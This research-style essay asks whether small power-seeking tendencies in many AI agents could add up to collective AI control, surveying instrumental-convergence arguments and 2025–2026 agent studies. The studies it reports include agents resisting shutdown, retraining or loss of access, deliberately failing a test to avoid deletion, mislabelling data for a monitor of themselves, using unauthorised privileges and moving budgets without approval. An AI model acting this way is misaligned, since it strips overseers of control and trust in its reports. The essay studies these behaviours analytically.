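# Whether slight power-seeking tendencies in individual AI agents add up to collective power

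## The question and the ideas it rests on

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, accounts or other software. Suppose a company asks one to move its customer records from an old database to a new one. The agent creates an access token, a string of characters that opens the old database to any program presenting it. It copies the records, checks them and reports that the job is done. It does not cancel the token, and nobody notices, so the token keeps working for months. A security officer would call this careless, but it transfers very little power from people to machines, because it only leaves one program able to open one database.

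If ten million agents did the same over a year, each leftover token would still be trivial, and so would other small surpluses: an hour of computing time beyond what the task needed, a budget nobody reclaimed, a process still running after its work was over. Some of these may reflect a slight inclination in the agents to keep what is useful. The question is whether such inclinations, negligible in one agent, could shift a significant share of resources and control to AI systems when millions of agents have them.

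*AI Security When Authorization Outlives Intent*, from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, describes an attack through Drift, a marketing product that connects an AI chat agent to customer databases. The attackers used forgotten tokens, which were months old, to get into more than 700 organisations. These attackers were human thieves, and the chat agent gained nothing. Leftover permissions let someone do more, but it takes more argument to show that an AI system benefits.

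### Agents, principals and holdings

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent's work as a loop. The system takes in its surroundings, reasons about what to do, acts and observes the result, repeating this until it reaches the goal or uses up its budget. The loop has no step for cleaning up afterwards. If the agent picked up an access token along the way, someone has to make returning it part of the task.

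*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) says that agents differ from chatbots in being "capable and permitted to undertake complex actions with little supervision". It compares agents to lawyers, financial advisers and personal assistants, who act for a client. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. In the example, the principal is the company with the two databases.

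A holding is anything an agent has at its disposal that widens what it can do, such as the token, a budget, computing time or an audience. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for agents, gives the example of an AI agent that runs a vending machine, and the machine's stock is also a holding. An agent can hold something without owning it, as when it has the use of the company's database. Principals intend their agents to have most of these holdings, and the worry concerns the ones the principal did not intend.

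An instrumental tendency is a disposition to keep or gain something because it is useful for many goals. The agent in the example may not have one. Perhaps its instructions left out the step of cancelling the token. A different agent might leave the same token in force because its training favoured keeping access, which is often useful for the next task. Counting leftover tokens would not distinguish the two cases, but the difference would show when the company came to cancel them. The forgetful agent would do nothing about it, while the other might sometimes request a renewal or find another way in.

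### Why different goals favour the same means

The case for expecting such tendencies goes back to *The Basic AI Drives*, in which the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The stock illustration comes from his lecture on that paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), which imagines a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so it has a strong reason to stay on. Extra time, energy and matter would also help it play chess, as they help with nearly any goal. The goal of playing chess therefore gives the robot reasons to protect itself and acquire resources, even if nobody designed it to fear death or want wealth.

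The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) proposes that certain intermediate aims raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These aims include self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Bostrom disliked the word "drive", which suggests an inner urge. Few people have a drive to fill in their tax return, but people with very different aims do it because trouble with the tax office would interfere with most of those aims.

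Most of the items on the list are forms of power, the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes (Alexander Turner and colleagues have since defined a formal measure of it, POWER). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a hide-and-seek experiment as an early sign of the pattern. Researchers trained two teams of simulated players in a space with movable blocks and ramps, rewarding hiders only for staying out of sight and seekers only for finding them. Both teams learned to control the objects around them because it served those goals. The hiders learned to move blocks and lock them in place to shut the seekers out. The seekers learned to get in with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to seize the ramp first and lock it away.

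It is unclear how much this experiment shows. Carlsmith (2021) also uses it in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a long report on catastrophic risk from AI, but adds that the trainers were not discouraging the players from grabbing blocks. They seem to have wanted to see whether tool use would emerge.

Whether a weak tendency ever shows depends a good deal on what the agent must give up to act on it. Carlsmith observes that most people will not devote themselves to founding a billion-dollar company, though most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Bostrom describes an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check the count again and again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if the agent gives up nothing to get more resources and has nothing better to do, it never has a reason to stop.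 An agent likewise gives up nothing by keeping a token it doesn't need, unless its goals or instructions count the surplus against it, and cancelling the token takes an extra step.

Philosophers have since distinguished what is useful to agents from what agents will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's wording combines the claim that certain things would help with many goals with the claim that many agents will pursue those things. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no chance of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people and the rule of law. Thorstad argues that a case for catastrophe needs the still stronger claim that agents will pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which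 defends a version of instrumental convergence, similarly concedes to the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction," since on Gallow's account randomly chosen desires produce only biases towards certain choices.

Arguing that small tendencies add up changes what must be shown to meet Thorstad's demand. If ten million agents each lean slightly towards keeping what is useful, perhaps no single one has to be very ambitious. But someone still has to show that so many slight tendencies would together have the effect that one agent's great ambition was supposed to have.

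The older arguments offer limited help with that, because their clearest cases are single, very powerful agents. Bostrom reasons mostly about a superintelligence without serious rivals, and grants that strategic considerations among competitors of similar strength complicate matters in ways nobody yet understands well. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the thesis but concludes that it is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. An agent with a spare database token has almost no chance of gaining that much power.

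### Carlsmith's two premises about the aggregate

Carlsmith comes closer to the present question, since two of the six premises in the report's main argument concern AI systems taken together. The argument covers the period up to 2070 and systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power, make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power would do for them. The first three premises are that such systems will become feasible, that there will be strong incentives to build them, and that safe ones will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use. The fourth is that some systems in use will seek power in unintended, high-impact ways, "collectively" causing more than $1 trillion of damage. The fifth is that some of this power-seeking will scale "in aggregate" until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity. The sixth is that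 this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe.

To each premise Carlsmith attaches a rough personal probability, conditional on the ones before it:

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become feasible | 65% | 65% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones much harder to build | 40% | 21% |
| Power-seeking collectively does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
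| It scales in aggregate to disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% |
| Disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

A year later Carlsmith raised the overall figure to more than 10%, and he acknowledges that all these numbers are unstable. The 40% is the relevant figure here. Carlsmith thought that even if AI systems had sought power and done a trillion dollars of damage, they would be somewhat more likely than not to fall short of disempowering humanity.

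There are several reasons for the gap. One is that damage is different from power. A trillion dollars in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, measures what people lost. An agent that wrecks a market while trying to get money may leave everyone poorer without gaining any power.

People would respond to harm on that scale with product recalls, new laws and perhaps outright bans, and Carlsmith expects some of these to work. A laboratory that sees an AI system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can shut it down. A system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers would be far harder to remove, so the outcome depends on which kind of case is typical. Power-seeking systems also face limits on computing, money and secrecy, as well as opposition from humans and from each other. The fifth premise requires a condition that is permanent and covers nearly everyone, and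 no dollar amount of harm implies that.

Neither premise was written with slight tendencies in mind. Carlsmith contrasts power-seeking AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning. Ten million forgotten tokens are mostly like contamination, so correction should be easier than in Carlsmith's scenario. But they do not resemble a trillion-dollar disaster, and without a disaster there may be little pressure to correct anything.

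### Three things "adds up" can mean

The claim that slight power-seeking tendencies add up may mean only that surplus holdings are large when totaled across all agents. Or it may mean that AI systems' share of all resources and control rises. In its strongest form, it means that people can no longer take that control back.

The total power that agents hold is a poor guide to their share of all power. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a billion access tokens are in force worldwide and agents hold ten million that they don't need, which is 1%. A year later there are two billion tokens, and agents hold fifteen million they don't need. Their surplus has grown by half, but its share of all tokens has fallen to 0.75%. This calculation treats all tokens as equal, though one may open a test database and another a payment system. A serious estimate of share has to weight each holding by what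 it lets an agent do, and count what people and their ordinary software gained over the same period.

The size of a share also doesn't determine whether people can reverse it. Banks hold most of their depositors' savings, and depositors can withdraw them whenever they like, but not all on the same day. Similarly, each principal might be able to dismiss its own AI agents, while all principals together could not dismiss theirs at once without bringing much of the economy to a halt. A small share may also be harder to reverse than a large one. If every issuer made tokens expire after a day, all fifteen million surplus tokens would be gone within a day, but a single token for the system that issues and cancels all the others might be enough to lock a company out of its own network.

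Reversal is the meaning closest to what policy documents call loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves that term for cases where one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public sources, instead treats it as a matter of degree that can build up through drift and dependency without any single event. On that view, total, share and reversal may blend into one another over time, but they still require different evidence. A count of leftover tokens is evidence about the total. Assessing share requires the same count for everyone else, and assessing reversal requires knowing what happens when people try to take the tokens away.

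### The steps the claim needs

Put in full, the claim that slight tendencies become collective power, meaning control held by AI systems taken together whether or not they coordinate, runs through these steps:

1. Individual agents at least sometimes keep or take more than a task needs, and do so because the surplus is useful.
2. Across many agents the surpluses add. They do not merely overlap, as a thousand tokens for the same database would, and one agent's gain is not just another agent's loss.
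3. The surpluses outlast the task, so that a sizeable stock survives although expiry dates and administrators keep removing some of it.
4. Existing holdings help agents to gain further ones.
5. Developers and customers, perhaps without meaning to, favour the agents in which the tendency is stronger, so that it becomes more common or more pronounced.
6. Scattered holdings turn into control that people cannot take back, either because agents act together or because too much depends on them.

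A large total requires only that surpluses occur, add up and last. A rising share does not strictly require growth or selection either, but without them a slight tendency would need a very large number of agents, or very slow removal, to make much difference. Even if all the earlier steps held, they might not lead to lasting control. Lasting control could also arise without any such tendency, because people delegate important decisions to AI systems under competitive pressure or out of trust. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls this route passive loss of control, and it is central to the gradual disempowerment argument. Any estimate of how much the agents' own tendencies contribute to a rising share has to exclude the part due to this delegation.

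## How often individual agents take or keep more than a task needs

The first step in the claim is that individual agents sometimes take or keep more than a task needs because the surplus is useful. Researchers can observe what an agent takes or keeps, but they have to infer why.

Suppose an agent restarts a crashed database through an administrator's account when an ordinary account would have been enough. It may have an instrumental tendency to favour wide access. It may have been trying only to finish the job, which can be called task drive, and used the first method that worked. Or it may have mistakenly inferred from its instructions that its principal intended it to use the administrator's account.

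Changing the situation helps tell these explanations apart. Clearer instructions should stop an agent that misread the old ones. If the extra access no longer helps with the present task, an agent with an instrumental tendency still has a reason to take it, but an agent with only task drive does not. Once the task is over, only an instrumental tendency gives the agent a reason to keep what it took.

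### Choosing a more powerful tool than the task needs

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks in areas such as coding, education and healthcare. Each task came with six tools, three with narrow permissions and three with broad ones, such as an administrator's override. Any one of the six could complete the task alone. Two AI judges and then human reviewers checked this, because an agent that turns to a broad tool after finding the narrow ones inadequate is not taking more than the task needs. The agent had up to five turns. The researchers counted a case as over-privileged if the agent used a broad tool before trying all three narrow ones.

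Six of the eleven models took or kept more than they needed in over 30% of the tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, did so in 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

These rates come from an environment where the first call to any narrow tool always returned a temporary error, such as a notice that the server was briefly unavailable. A second call succeeded. The broad tools worked the first time. In one task, a user asked the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. The enrolment tool returned an error and a request to try again. The agent, which ran on the small model Qwen3-4B, instead called an administrative tool that forces the entry through and skips the usual checks.

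GPT-5.2 usually turned to a broad tool only after narrow ones had failed. It went straight to a broad tool in 5 of the 544 tasks, or about 1%. It used one in 13 more tasks after trying one narrow tool, and in another 35 after trying two. If the narrow tools had worked the first time, GPT-5.2 would presumably have finished most of those 48 tasks without a broad tool, so 1% is probably the better estimate of how often it uses one when nothing fails.

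This pattern fits task drive better than an instrumental tendency, since an agent that favoured broad access for its own sake would have little reason to start with the narrow tool. Misreading explains little of it, because the instructions left the choice open. All six tools were authorised, and the agent could retry or switch after a failure. The models mostly seem indifferent to surplus authority. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) attributes part of the problem to the software around the model. That software rarely shows the model the downsides of its unused authority or gives it an explicit way to hand authority back, so even an agent with no inclination to keep a permission may be unable to return it.

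In one group of 91 tasks, the broad tools made a permanent change where a temporary one would have been enough. Using them comes closer to keeping more than the task needs, because the change remains even if the agent made it only to finish the task. This was the most frequent of the study's five kinds of excess for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.7, occurring in 6.6%, 16.5% and 52.7% of these tasks, respectively.

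Ordinary safety training did not reliably lower the over-privileged rate. Yang and colleagues tested two models before and after training them to refuse harmful requests. The rate fell from 68.8% to 62.5% in one model and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other, although both became much better at refusing.

The researchers then trained three small Qwen models to choose tools. The models saw worked examples and then practised, with a full reward for finishing with narrow tools alone, a small reward for at least trying all of them, and a penalty for using a broad tool too early. The rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and its scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed. In both the practice tasks and the test, each narrow tool failed once and then worked, so part of the improvement may be a learned habit of trying again. That would still be useful, but it might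 not carry over to a tool that fails five times.

### Acting outside what the principal authorised

In those tasks the agent was allowed to use every tool. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, studied agents that do things their principals have not allowed. They collected 44 documented cases and used them to build AuthorizationBench, a benchmark of 286 tasks. Each task specifies the instruction, what counts as finishing, and particular actions that the principal has not authorised. The software did not block those actions, and an agent could finish every task without them.

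The 6,864 runs covered four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). The agent took at least one of the listed actions in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness.

The 19.2% rate includes both cases where agents gained something and cases where they only exceeded their authority. In one task, the principal wants help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent posts the principal's code there, which exceeds its authority but gains it nothing. In other cases the agent gains at least information. Gemini 3.8 Flash, told to find a quarterly target in its workspace, searched folders outside the workspace and read a private finance file.

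The tasks also contain 14 kinds of pressure, as Zhang and colleagues count them, that are known to cause trouble. Five are in the principal's instructions or settings, such as a vague limit or a phrase with two reasonable readings. The others include a permitted route that takes more steps than the shortcut, and a tempting item right beside the one the task concerns. These pressures can lead an agent to misread its instructions or to overreach in order to finish the task, but none offers it an advantage that would outlast the task.

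More reasoning made almost no difference to how often agents overstepped, which was 19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. Agents that consulted the principal before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the others. This gap is consistent with misreading being a large part of the problem, since the simulated principal answered questions about what it wanted and refused unauthorised proposals. But agents may ask more often in easier cases, and the researchers warn against treating the link as causal.

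Each run was limited to five minutes and 35 turns. An agent could overstep in that time, but the runs were too short to show whether it would keep its access for weeks.

### Taking money and computing time

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested resource gathering more directly. It put ten models into seven simulated workplace situations, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that usually broke the rules. In one, a cloud service is about to run short of money, and the agent can move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the agent has to submit a job to a GPU cluster before a deadline and can use a more privileged account that nobody assigned to it. Other situations let the agent disable controls that would shut down its machine, or leave hidden notes for its own later sessions. Software checked what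 had changed in the simulated system rather than relying on the agent's report.

Agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Three of the seven tasks, including the budget task, produced 73 cases. The other four, including the processor account and the hidden notes, produced 13 cases in 960 runs, or 1.4%.

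Each task came in eight versions, and comparing them shows more about why agents took the shortcut than the overall rate does. In the basic version, which forbade the shortcut and left the official route open, agents took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs (about 2%). When the researchers blocked the official route, the figure rose to 37 of 210 (nearly 18%). Telling the agent that success was critical did not change the rate.

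Two more versions permitted the shortcut, which involved moving resources or widening the agent's access. Agents took it in about 8% of runs when it helped with the task and in about 0.5% when it did not. Any appreciable instrumental tendency should have shown up in the second case. But it might have stayed hidden because the jobs were short and isolated, which gave agents little reason to save credits for later.

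Misreading explains few of the 86 cases. The researchers reviewed the records and found that the agent had taken a shortcut to complete the task in 83 of them. In 74 of those 83, it had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant policy or another document that set out the limit before breaking it, though it may not always have understood what it opened.

Models could behave very differently in the same situation. When the official route was blocked and the agent was 500 credits short, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and noted that finance would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. In a small follow-up by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs with the official route blocked. Adding either a reminder of the policy or an approved way to report being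 stuck reduced this to 4 of 18. The reporting option would help if the agents took the shortcut because they had no acceptable way to stop.

### Avoiding shutdown: the 2025 experiments

Researchers have studied shutdown more than any other case. The best-known experiments come from Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Thorstad (2026) describes their design in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Thirteen models had to solve a series of mathematics problems, fetching each new one with a command. Partway through, each model received a message that its next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer more of the problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

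Those figures come from runs with no instruction to allow the shutdown. When Palisade added one, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction took priority over everything else reduced its resistance to 2%.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar but stricter experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which counted anything except immediate compliance with a shutdown message as failure. Gemini complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. When it was told in advance that a shutdown message might come and that it should obey, it complied in 84%. When the instructions gave obeying priority over every other instruction and explained how to obey, it complied in all 1,000. It still complied every time when the message added that Gemini would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. The same instructions also worked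 on o3 and o4-mini.

The team also delayed the shutdown until after the model had submitted its answers. All three models then complied in every run, without any special wording. A model that favoured staying in operation would have had as much reason to resist after the mathematics as before it. Gemini's written reasoning is also evidence against such a preference. In the runs where it had advance notice and still did not comply, it wrote that it needed to finish its main task or at least avoid losing its work.

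Google DeepMind takes this as evidence that the instructions were ambiguous, because the user had asked for two incompatible things without saying which mattered more. But even in Google DeepMind's version of the test, Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than Google DeepMind's, so a principal who thinks their instructions are clear may be wrong. In many of the failed runs, Gemini also raised the possibility that getting around the shutdown was the real puzzle.

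People disagreed in the comments under that post about what counts as instrumental reasoning. One critic argued that following an instruction does not show that the model lacked such reasoning, because it may well have recognised that being switched off would stop it from finishing its task but given more weight to a clear order. A respondent distinguished a narrow form of instrumental convergence, in which shutdown would interrupt the model's particular task, from a general form, in which training has left the model inclined to preserve itself whatever it is doing. The respondent argued that the narrow form explained everything in the experiment. The critic answered that the general form is only the narrow reasoning applied to more and more tasks.

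Both sides can agree on what the models did but disagree about whether task drive would broaden into an instrumental tendency as agents take on longer and more varied work. A mathematics test that takes minutes cannot settle that. Thorstad adds that Palisade studied a single task, and that the resistance that persisted came largely from one of the thirteen models. The results from the other twelve might even count as evidence against widespread resistance.

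### Avoiding shutdown: the 2026 results

The newer tests draw on more varied work. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a stop request at various points in recordings of agents doing programming jobs, then had seven models respond. The models could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from the trusted operator. Across 63,000 tests, they failed to comply in 0.8%, 1.4% and 3.6% of cases on the three collections of jobs. Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7% on one collection, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 reached at most 0.3% on any of them.

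The signature matters a great deal. In earlier runs with no signature and no named operator, Fable 5 failed 23.0% of the time on one collection, compared with 0.0% in the main test, and Qwen failed 47.5% of the time. Some of this caution is reasonable, since an unsigned line telling an agent to stop could come from an attacker. When the researchers planted false stop requests in files the agents read, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, and Fable 5 obeyed one. A test that gives agents no way to verify a stop request may therefore count reasonable suspicion as resistance.

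Some agents carried on even after verifying the request. Across all failures, whether or not the agent had verified the request, the reasons agents gave included that the request looked suspicious (8% to 39% of cases, depending on the collection), that the task came first (12% to 26%), and that the work was nearly finished (5% to 14%). In one collection, agents gave no reason in just over half of the failures. Biyani and colleagues recorded the response to only one request, so it is unknown how many of these agents would have stopped at a second.

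*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a different team, reports much higher rates. In each conversation, a simulated person asked the agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to accept retraining or pass its work to a replacement. If the agent acted to block, postpone or undo a decision to shut it down, replace it, restrict it or retrain it, the study counted this as self-preservation, even if the agent had some other motive. Agents did this in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes with 15 models, and the rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

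The definition includes agents that protest and then comply, but in 70% of the cases that met it, or about 18% of all episodes, the step the principal needed never happened. Claude Haiku 5.5 often handed the decision back to the person. The researchers counted this as delay because the person had already delegated the decision, although many principals would be glad to be asked.

Agents showed self-preservation most often when they had to give up access or computing resources. They did so in 69% of those episodes, well above the rate when they had to accept shutdown, and all 15 models did it at least sometimes. Of these experiments, this is the closest to the case of the leftover database token. However, the figure comes from few situations, because nine types of decision share 46 basic scenarios. The researchers had also set every pressure in those scenarios high. Typically, the agent faced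 a severe and permanent loss, and nobody was going to review what it did.

### Evidence that agents protect themselves

Zhang and colleagues also built matched pairs of scenarios that differ in whether the agent's decision affects the agent itself. In one pair, agents labelled transcripts that would train a lie detector for AI systems. They mislabelled deceptive transcripts in 21% of episodes when the detector would monitor the agent itself, and in 7% when it would monitor another agent or a human employee. In another pair, agents deliberately gave wrong answers on a knowledge test in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% when the score had no such consequence.

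Task drive and misreading do not easily explain these differences, because the job stayed the same and only the consequences for the agent changed. Models may be acting out a familiar character, the AI that fears deletion, but this makes little practical difference to the principal if the model has access to real tools. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests for the same bias in models' judgements by detecting logical inconsistencies, such as a model judging the same upgrade differently when it is the system to be replaced. That test covers decisions in hypothetical cases, whereas the SurvAIval pairs record what agents did.

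Two further pairs limit the conclusion. A coding agent that had to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Agents also resisted a cost cut at least as often when it threatened an ordinary piece of software (64% of episodes) as when it threatened the agent itself (51%). So some of what looks like self-preservation protects other people or the work. None of the pairs tests why agents are especially reluctant to give up access.

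Agents usually resisted by not acting. When an agent had to carry out the step itself, it tended to agree and then delay until the episode ended, and 82% of resisting agents blocked the outcome this way. Agents resisted slightly more often when the step would happen by default, but they stopped it in fewer than half of those cases. Agents are therefore more likely to keep a permission that lasts until they cancel it than one that expires by itself.

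### Which explanation matters for the total

The reason an agent has more than a task needs affects how long the surplus lasts, and so how much can build up. It doesn't affect the total on any one day, because a token left active through a misunderstanding opens the same database as one kept on purpose.

Misreadings are the easiest to correct. In the mathematics test, Gemini stopped failing to comply after one change of wording, and a developer can make such a change for every copy of a model at once. Misreadings can also make an agent comply when it shouldn't, as when Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped work because of a false request in a file.

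Task drive creates a surplus mainly when the permitted way of doing the task fails. Once the task is done, the agent has no reason to return or defend what it took, so an administrator who takes it back should meet no opposition. That changes if the task never ends. An agent with a standing instruction to keep a company's costs low always has a use for its extra access, so in practice its task drive would be hard to distinguish from an instrumental tendency.

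An instrumental tendency matters most for a lasting total, because it gives the agent a reason to interfere with removal of the surplus. A surplus that lasts ten times as long needs to arise only a tenth as often to leave the same amount in place, so a rare inclination to keep things could outweigh common carelessness about tools. This explanation also has the least evidence. The best evidence comes from the matched pairs in SurvAIval, which show some agents protecting their own continued operation and freedom from monitoring. The pairs do not show agents accumulating resources.

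These rates cannot simply be multiplied by the number of agents in use, because each applies to situations that researchers designed to tempt agents. Suppose, hypothetically, that the official route fails in one task out of twenty. Based on the results from *Instrumental Choices*, agents would then take the forbidden shortcut in about 2.7% of tasks. If the official route fails in half of tasks, they would take it in nearly 10%. Both estimates cover only tasks where a useful shortcut is available. Counting how often that happens in ordinary use would improve the estimates more than another benchmark would.

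| Test | Rate | What it is a rate of | Explanation it best supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, tool choice | Below 10% to 64.9%, by model | Tasks in which the agent used a broad tool while a sufficient narrow one was untried; narrow tools always failed at first | Task drive, with indifference to surplus authority |
| Zhang and colleagues, AuthorizationBench | 19.2% | Runs with at least one listed unauthorised action, whether or not the agent gained anything | Misreading and task drive |
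| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, all versions | 5.1% | Runs in which the agent took a shortcut, including versions that permitted it | Task drive |
| The same test, official route blocked | 17.6% | Runs in which the agent took a forbidden shortcut and had no permitted way to finish | Task drive |
| Palisade Research, as Thorstad reports it | 88% to 95% for three models | Runs in which the model kept answering questions despite a shutdown warning, with no instruction to allow shutdown | Task drive and misreading |
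| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93%, falling to 0% with clear priorities | Runs without immediate compliance | Misreading and task drive |
| Biyani and colleagues, with signature check | 0.8% to 3.6%, by collection | Responses that did not comply with a single genuine stop request | Task drive, with some doubt about who was asking |
| Zhang and colleagues, SurvAIval, all decisions | 26.4% | Episodes with any resistance, from protest to sabotage | Mixed, including self-protection |
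| The same test, giving up access or computing resources | 69% | Episodes with any resistance, in scenarios with every pressure set high | Unclear |

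## Adding small gains across a population of agents

If agents sometimes keep more than a task needs, the total surplus depends on how many tasks they carry out and how long each surplus lasts. A simple model with invented figures illustrates how these two factors combine.

Let N agents each do k tasks a day. With probability p, a task leaves a surplus of size a. Each day a fraction d of the existing surplus disappears, because it expires or somebody takes it back. The stock of surplus, S, then changes from one day to the next as follows:

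S tomorrow = (1 − d) × S today + Nkpa

A small stock grows, because more arrives each day than disappears. Growth stops when the daily loss, dS, equals the daily gain, Nkpa. The stock therefore settles at

S = Nkpa / d

If ten million agents each do 20 tasks a day, they do 200 million in total. If one task in a thousand leaves behind a surplus credential, such as an access token or a password, the agents leave 200,000 of them a day. One in a thousand is far lower than most rates in tests designed to tempt agents.

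| How long a surplus credential lasts on average | Stock after 30 days | Stock after a year | Where the stock settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| 30 days | 3.8 million | 6 million | 6 million |
| Nobody removes it and it never expires | 6 million | 73 million | It keeps growing |

The agents behave identically in all three rows. After a year, the largest stock of credentials is 365 times the smallest, solely because of what happens to the credentials after the agents obtain them.

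The settled stock is a case of Little's law, a result from queueing theory which states that the average number of items in a system equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time they stay. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) explains it with a supermarket. If 100 customers an hour come in and each stays half an hour, the shop holds 50 customers on average. The law holds because the total time customers spend inside is the same whether you add up the number present at each moment or the length of each visit. Customers can arrive in bursts and leave in any order without affecting the result. An auditor who knows how many surplus credentials appear each day and how many exist on average can therefore work out the average time they last.

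Little also shows that the law applies to each class of items separately, and that the stocks of the classes add up to the total. This matters when a few items last much longer than the rest. Suppose 99% of the 200,000 daily credentials last one day and 1% last a year. The short-lived ones contribute 198,000 to the settled stock, while the long-lived ones contribute 730,000, or almost four-fifths of it. The average life is under five days, so an administrator who saw only that figure would be unlikely to notice the problem.

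Ten million agents is a modest figure by current projections. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many agents new hardware could run, counting each continuously running session as one agent. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page gives the range as 33 to 171 million simultaneous sessions of the most capable models, using the memory chips shipped through 2027. At the example's rates, that many agents would leave 660,000 to 3.4 million surplus credentials a day. The session figures are estimates of capacity, and Li and Bye leave open whether there will be enough demand to use it.

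*Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) treats a controlling agent and its internal helpers as one unit if they act as one system. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) considers measuring computation instead, which avoids having to decide where one system ends and another begins. The choice of method makes little difference to the total surplus. If an agent and its 16 helpers count as one, N is smaller but k is larger, and the number of tasks stays the same.

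### Why scale leaves the share unchanged

More agents leave more surplus, but they also hold more of what they legitimately need. Suppose each of the ten million agents needs five credentials for its work. Together they hold 50 million legitimate credentials. If surplus credentials last 30 days on average, the agents also hold 6 million of those, or 10.7% of the total. With 100 million agents, both counts are ten times larger, so the surplus is still 10.7%.

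AI's share of all credentials can rise, but mostly because people are using more agents. Suppose people and ordinary software hold 944 million credentials, so that the ten million agents have 5.6% of the world's billion. If the number of agents grows tenfold and nothing else changes, their share rises to 37%. It would rise to almost 35% even if agents kept only the credentials they needed. If everyone else's credentials also grew tenfold, AI's share would stay at 5.6%, even though the agents' surplus would be ten times as large.

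This reasoning assumes that each agent behaves the same way however many others there are. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) reports a case where that assumption fails. In its experiments, agents working for different researchers shared an overnight computing budget. In groups of four, 66% of Claude Sonnet 5 agents did something, compared with only 10% in groups of sixteen. The average number of active agents was therefore lower in the larger groups, at about 1.6 rather than 2.6, whereas multiplying the small-group figure by four would have predicted more than ten. The groups of different sizes faced different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole drop.

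The surplus share could also rise with scale if administrators fell behind. They might cancel leftover credentials promptly for a thousand agents but not for a million. The removal rate d would then fall as N grew, and the surplus would grow faster than the number of agents.

### Holdings that add and holdings that overlap

Money is the simplest gain to add up. If ten million agents each have a dollar left in their budgets, the total is ten million dollars, but nobody can spend it as one sum unless the agents or their principals pool it. Computing time also adds up, at least for work that can be divided into independent parts.

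Reserved computing time is less reliable as a measure. *Flex* (2020) examined records of a Google computing cluster from May 2011. On average, the programs running there together requested 1.1 times the cluster's processor capacity but used only 43% of it. These were ordinary programs, but agents that reserve more than they need would also inflate a total based on reservations.

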